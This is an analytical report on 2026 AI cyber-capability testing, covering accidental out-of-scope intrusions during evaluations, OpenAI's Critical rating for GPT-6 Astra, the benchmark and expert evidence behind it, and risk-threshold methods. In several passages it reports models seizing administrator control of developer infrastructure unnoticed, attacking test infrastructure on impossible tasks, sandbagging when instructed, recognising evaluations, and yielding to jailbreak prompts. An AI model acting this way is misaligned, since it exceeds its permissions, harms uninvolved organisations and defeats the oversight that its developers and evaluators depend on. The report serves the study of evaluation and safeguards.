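| 12 | 57 percentage points | 1.2% |
| 48 | 28 percentage points | 4.7% |
| 192 | 14 percentage points | 17.5% |

Nobody has published a value for $q$, and it probably changes as models improve, because the skills that make a model better at the test may also help it escape the test environment. Safe tests of older models are therefore weak evidence that testing the next one will be safe. A single mistake may also cause several accidents if every run shares the same faulty set-up, in which case the formula understates the damage.

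Lin and colleagues had the university's permission to attack its network, but the organisations that the models reached by accident had not consented, which makes the problem more serious.

Evaluators can reduce the risk by testing models with safeguards disabled on isolated copies of real systems, and by running live tests only where the system's owner has agreed and someone is ready to stop the model. These tests are less realistic, because a copy has no real users and a consenting owner expects an attack, but that loss seems acceptable for most questions about capability. "Zero Energy" was offline and still revealed a large jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

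Stopping tests altogether also carries risks. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations the same summer that criminals began using ARTEX. A short halt to repair a faulty set-up is easy to justify, but a long one would leave defenders knowing less about new models while attackers kept experimenting.

### Did accidents move policy more than planned tests?

The accidents changed the developers' behaviour faster than any planned test had. AISI's alarming April results on Mythos Preview did not lead any company to stop training, but OpenAI stopped within weeks of the Hugging Face incident. An accident is harder to dismiss as artificial than a test, and it creates victims, legal exposure and pressure from customers.

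Planned work influenced governments more than the sequence of events in the autumn suggests. Voluntary government tests began in 2024, and the warnings to the banks and the June order both came before the Hugging Face incident. The clearest new government response to the accidents was the Senate inquiry. The accidents probably also contributed to the September accord, but Amodei's essay and a wider debate about the pace of AI development came in the same month.

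Planned demonstrations of what Mythos Preview could do led to limits on access and plans for a government benchmark. The accidents drew attention to how developers contain and supervise models before release, which a capability score does not measure. Criminal attacks mainly led to advice for defenders, much of which the agencies had been giving for years.

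## OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical

Governments responded to most of these cases with advice and voluntary schemes, so developers still decided for themselves when a model needed stronger precautions. Many decide by testing each new model against their own capability thresholds. OpenAI's thresholds are in its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for computer security, the first time it had given any model the framework's highest rating.

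### What High and Critical mean

The framework has two levels for cyber capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of these levels with other developers' thresholds.

| Level | Finding and exploiting flaws | Carrying out whole attacks |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Automates operations from start to finish against "reasonably hardened targets" |
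| Critical | Develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human intervention | Can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from a general goal |

A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions for a level, but for High it must also remove obstacles that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. Security specialists call a system hardened when its owner has closed the known weaknesses and switched on the available protections.

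Both Critical conditions concern what a model can do to well-protected targets. Ordinary benchmarks cannot establish this, because they usually supply a known flaw and leave out some of the protections such targets have. Success against a real, up-to-date system is much better evidence, but one success does not show that the model could succeed against "many" systems.

The framework gives no number for "many". Jackson and colleagues criticise these thresholds for using vague words such as "reasonably", and for drawing a strict yes/no line when the evidence is usually probabilistic. Some developers have tried numerical thresholds. In its 2023 draft framework, OpenAI suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped this for unknown reasons. Magic, another AI developer, set its threshold at a tenfold fall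 in the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure.

OpenAI's public summary of Critical is also looser than the framework's definition. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That statement would still be true if a person guided some of the steps, whereas the framework rules out human intervention.

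### Seven months from High to Critical

By the end of 2025 OpenAI expected its models to reach High soon. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that their scores on capture-the-flag tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High, although it had not shown that the model met the definition. At this level OpenAI had to guard against misuse, and it did so by training models to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers on conversations and looking for attackers among its users. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* reports that OpenAI extended the approach to a general-purpose model in March.

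GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at High that summer. OpenAI reported that the model could find vulnerabilities and build parts of exploits but could not carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations. It paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. OpenAI also began monitoring the model's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training, and promised to have government agencies and outside organisations test it.

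OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. At this level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against attackers who misuse the model and against harmful actions the model takes without authorisation. Because of the second risk, it requires safeguards even when only OpenAI's staff use the model. An experimental version of Astra had already shown this risk during a test, when it gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure and staff did not notice immediately, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*.

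Before release, OpenAI had to conclude that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test with prompts designed to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one prompt in twelve still worked, so the company also relied on classifiers and monitoring. In another test, the models faced very hard or impossible tasks and could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

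The rating affected how OpenAI released Astra but did not prevent the release, which began on 3 September. The Indian Express article *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that the public version could review code for security problems but refused to write proof-of-concept exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced cyber functions first, and OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue, one of its access programmes. The company warned ordinary users that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

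### Which evidence fits the definition

OpenAI cited benchmarks, tests supervised by its own experts, and an outside assessment by Irregular. These sources of evidence vary widely in how closely they match the definition of Critical.

| Evidence | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Bearing on Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, 41 known flaws | 100% | 78.5% | Little, because the benchmark is saturated |
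| 20 newer flaws in the same software | Many more full attacks, and two zero-days | Fewer full attacks | Some, but only one component of a browser |
| Sandbox Bench, 22 targets | 10 solved | 1 solved | Some, because nearly all the flaws are zero-days |
| Expert-led tests of a browser and an operating system | Succeeded in both | No result published | The closest match |
| FrontierCyber, 226 challenges | 86 solved | 34 solved | Strong on real systems, but no success on fully hardened ones |
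| CyScenarioBench, 10 attack scenarios | 59% average success | 27% average success | Some, on whole attacks |

The perfect score on ExploitBench drew the most attention, but it is the weakest item. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch for it, so it doesn't have to discover anything. OpenAI gave full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ended with the model running its own code. A model that succeeded in only half of its attempts would have a

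$$(1 - 0.5^5)^{41} \approx 0.27$$

chance of scoring 100%, if each attempt were independent.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that contamination may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw from 2023, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in. Either flaw would serve an attacker's purpose, but the result reflects memory as well as skill. Astra reached 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so the benchmark can no longer measure improvements.

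OpenAI therefore built a version of the test with 20 serious flaws in the JavaScript engine V8 that became public between June and August, after Astra's training data ended in April. Astra did much worse on these recent flaws than on older ones, but while working on the tasks it found two zero-days and used them in its attacks. This is direct evidence that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws, although V8 on its own lacks some of the protections of a complete browser.

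The expert-led tests come closest to the definition. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel, along with common research tools, internet access and up to 64 subagents. The experts could intervene for safety and check results, but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that the build it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra needed less than 12 hours to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

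The browser attack achieved "unsandboxed code execution", meaning that it escaped the browser's sandbox and could run commands on the computer itself. The Indian Express incorrectly explained the term as running code without first testing it in a separate environment.

OpenAI withheld the product names and technical details because the flaws might still have been unpatched. It also did not report how many attempts it made or what they cost. OpenAI gave two different accounts of the operating-system attack. *Path to Astra* describes a combination of several flaws, while the system card describes a finished exploit that used one. The discrepancy barely affects the rating, but outsiders can't determine which account is right.

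Irregular tested Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same snapshot of FrontierCyber, its set of challenges on real software and devices. Astra solved 38% of them and Sol 15%. Astra found a flaw in a widely used database system that let anyone with network access to the server run commands on it. It also found a flaw that let a phone app change or delete text messages that the app had permission only to read. In another challenge, Astra exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so that attack alone would not have worked on an ordinary user's browser.

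Success rates did not fall steadily as predicted difficulty rose. Astra solved 63% of the challenges Irregular labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones and 17% of the Hard ones. The labels are therefore a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for these models, although the overall comparison between the models doesn't depend on the labels. Neither model solved any of the seven Elite challenges, but with so few, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's success rate on challenges of this kind extends up to 41%.

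Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI reported one on the official release of a browser. Both findings can be right, because Irregular's tests had no public internet access, OpenAI may have spent much more on each target, and the two organisations may mean different things by "hardened". Still, the evidence that best fits the definition of Critical came from OpenAI, and Irregular's outside assessment did not confirm it.

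The published evidence also covered only a few systems. Astra had successfully attacked two hardened systems and several less protected ones, and a strict reader could have argued that these were not "many" critical systems and kept Astra at High. OpenAI's decision still seems right, because Astra had found and exploited unknown flaws in two very different and heavily examined programs within two days each, and nothing suggested that its skill was limited to those two.

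There was less evidence in September that Astra could carry out novel attacks from start to finish. Its average score on CyScenarioBench had doubled, but in Irregular's tests of evasion (avoiding detection) it scored 52%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The strongest evidence came on 1 December, when AISI reported that both Astra models had broken into "Zero Energy". EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes this as a test of novel attacks on a hardened corporate network, a description close to the framework's wording. However, the network had a configuration error and no security team.

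### Critical models for everyday use

OpenAI used the Critical rating again in November, first for a specialised model and then for its general ones. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, had been rated High. OpenAI's researchers had used the new model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high-severity. They also developed exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown.

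These numbers are far larger than those OpenAI had in September, and Mozilla's ratings make the Firefox result easier to trust. But they come from only two programs, and people worked with the model, so they don't show how much it could do alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor. At first, only selected customers in Daybreak Red, a programme for authorised security testing, could use the model.

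GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by thezvi that quotes the system card, reports that OpenAI rated both as Critical. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens for Astra and $2 for Sol. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that another version of GPT-6.2, for ordinary chats by paying ChatGPT users, is also Critical.

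The cyber rating did not change between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it could not have gone up because OpenAI has no level above Critical. Like a saturated benchmark, the rating no longer separates the company's best models from one another, or even from a model that costs a quarter as much. Judging whether the danger has grown requires looking at the tests behind the rating.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* complained that OpenAI had put on general sale what it had restricted to vetted teams two weeks earlier, and that anyone probing a bank's website could now use it. This ignores the difference between what a model can do and what its safeguards let users do with it, but it is a fair warning about how much depends on those safeguards. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to trick into harmful answers in some respects, and adjusted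 their refusals to compensate.

### Acting before the danger is certain

OpenAI required less evidence to tighten its controls than to assign the Critical rating. It tightened the controls in August because it could not rule out the danger, and it assigned the rating in September because it thought the tests had demonstrated the danger. If it had waited for the September finding to tighten the controls, staff would have worked with Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

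A simple calculation shows when a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose that it costs $C$, that the model has the dangerous ability with probability $p$, and that the expected loss without the precaution would be $L$ if it does. If the precaution prevents the whole loss, it is worth taking when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

If a harm is expected to cause $1 billion in losses, a precaution that costs $20 million is justified when the probability of harm is at least 2%, but one that costs $400 million is justified only when it is at least 40%. A company can therefore reasonably encrypt a model's weights on weak evidence and still require much stronger evidence before withholding the model from defenders for a year.

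The main argument for acting early is that tests can miss an ability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability. It also found that Astra could sometimes underperform undetected when instructed to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. Neither finding proves that a model has hidden an ability without being told to, but both make it less reassuring when a model fails a capability test.

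The drawback is that nobody can completely rule out a danger, so a company that always acts on this basis could end up restricting every new model. People could then learn little from the rating about what a model can do. For example, OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology because the model passed the company's thresholds on three of four written tests, two of which may be saturated. On one of the tests it passed, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% threshold, but OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%.

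Counting refusals this way is a sensible way to avoid underestimating the model, but the result does not demonstrate that Astra helps novices do laboratory work. OpenAI also drew on earlier laboratory studies of uplift, and it acknowledges that further studies might change its conclusion. It had said in June 2025 that it was preparing for a High rating in biology, and more than a year later it still described the rating as a precaution. In computer security, by contrast, OpenAI replaced its suspicion with test results in less than a month.

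Waiting for a demonstration worked well enough for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI kept it below Critical because it failed against hardened targets, and the model later failed every run on "Zero Energy". The best policy is probably to take quick, reversible precautions while the evidence is uncertain and to set a deadline for the company to run a decisive test.

### Two ways to connect tests with harm

A threshold based on ability alone doesn't show how much a model would change real attacks. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a March 2025 paper by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, tries to fill this gap. It divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance through exploitation to the attacker's final goal. The team chose seven typical attack patterns from more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat researchers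 had recorded.

For each pattern, they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, effort or expertise from human attackers. AI matters most where it reduces those requirements. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours, 60 of them spent writing the exploit. If a model cuts the writing time by 90%, the attack takes 46 hours. If writing the exploit takes only five of the 100 hours, the same improvement saves 4.5 hours.

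Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges covering the different stages of an attack. Gemini 2.0 Flash, then an experimental model, solved 12 of them but none of the 12 hardest. They concluded that it could not carry out whole attacks or give much help with serious ones. That result is out of date, but their complaint that evaluators neglected evasion and staying hidden in a network is still useful. Astra improved greatly in exploitation but not in evasion, which suggests that it may help an attacker much less against a closely monitored network than against a poorly monitored one.

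Jackson and colleagues proposed using Bayesian networks in January 2026. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain factors, called nodes, with arrows from each factor to those it influences. Each node has a probability that depends on the nodes pointing to it. When new evidence such as a test result arrives, a program recalculates the probabilities throughout the network.

A small example with invented numbers shows how a test result can change an estimate of harm. Experts start with a 20% probability that a new model can exploit hardened systems. Models with this ability get a full score on an old benchmark 95% of the time, but so do 60% of models without it. After a full score, the probability of the ability is

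$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.95}{0.20 \times 0.95 + 0.80 \times 0.60} \approx 0.28.$$

The model then breaks into a hardened browser in an expert-led test. Models with the ability do this 70% of the time, and models without it 5% of the time. This result raises the probability to 85%.

To estimate the probability of harm, the network must include the probability that attackers get around the model's safeguards, as well as the probability that the model has the ability. Suppose the probability of a serious attack within a year is 30% if the model has the ability and attackers get around its safeguards, and 2% otherwise.

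| Evidence so far | Model has the ability | Serious attack, if safeguards fail with 10% probability | Serious attack, if they fail with 1% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Full benchmark score | 28% | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Full score and expert-led success | 85% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

If the company had set 3% as the most risk it would accept, the risk estimated from the benchmark score would not have exceeded that limit, but the estimate from the expert-led test would have. Better safeguards would then bring the risk back below 3%. If the company published the weights and attackers could remove every safeguard, the risk would be about 26%.

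The method makes assumptions visible, so critics can dispute a particular number, but it doesn't ensure that the numbers are right. Jackson and colleagues suggest combining data with expert estimates and giving more weight to more confident experts. But confident experts have been wrong in these cases, both about novices in a laboratory and about how long "Zero Energy" would last. The example also treats the two test results as independent, given the model's ability. If the model had memorised flaws that helped it in both tests, the calculation would count the same advantage twice. Someone also still has to justify treating 3% as acceptable.

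### Companies that grade their own models

OpenAI wrote the definition of Critical, ran the most important tests, chose the rating and sells the model. It also decides which evaluations to retire, and a change in how it scored ExploitBench slightly raised the results. Its interests could bias the rating in either direction, because a Critical rating costs money and delays sales but also advertises the model's power to customers who want security tools.

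Outside organizations also tested Astra. Irregular found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI, which does not sell anything, later concluded that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its assessment but still published a limitation that weakened OpenAI's case, which is a good sign that it reported what it found.

Outside testing addresses only part of the objection. AISI published its results almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra, so they could confirm the rating but not inform the original decision. Outside testers also measure what a model can do, while OpenAI alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. According to Yeni Şafak, Sam Altman told reporters that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. The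 government does not appear to have published an account of the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials examined the safeguards closely or only the model's abilities.
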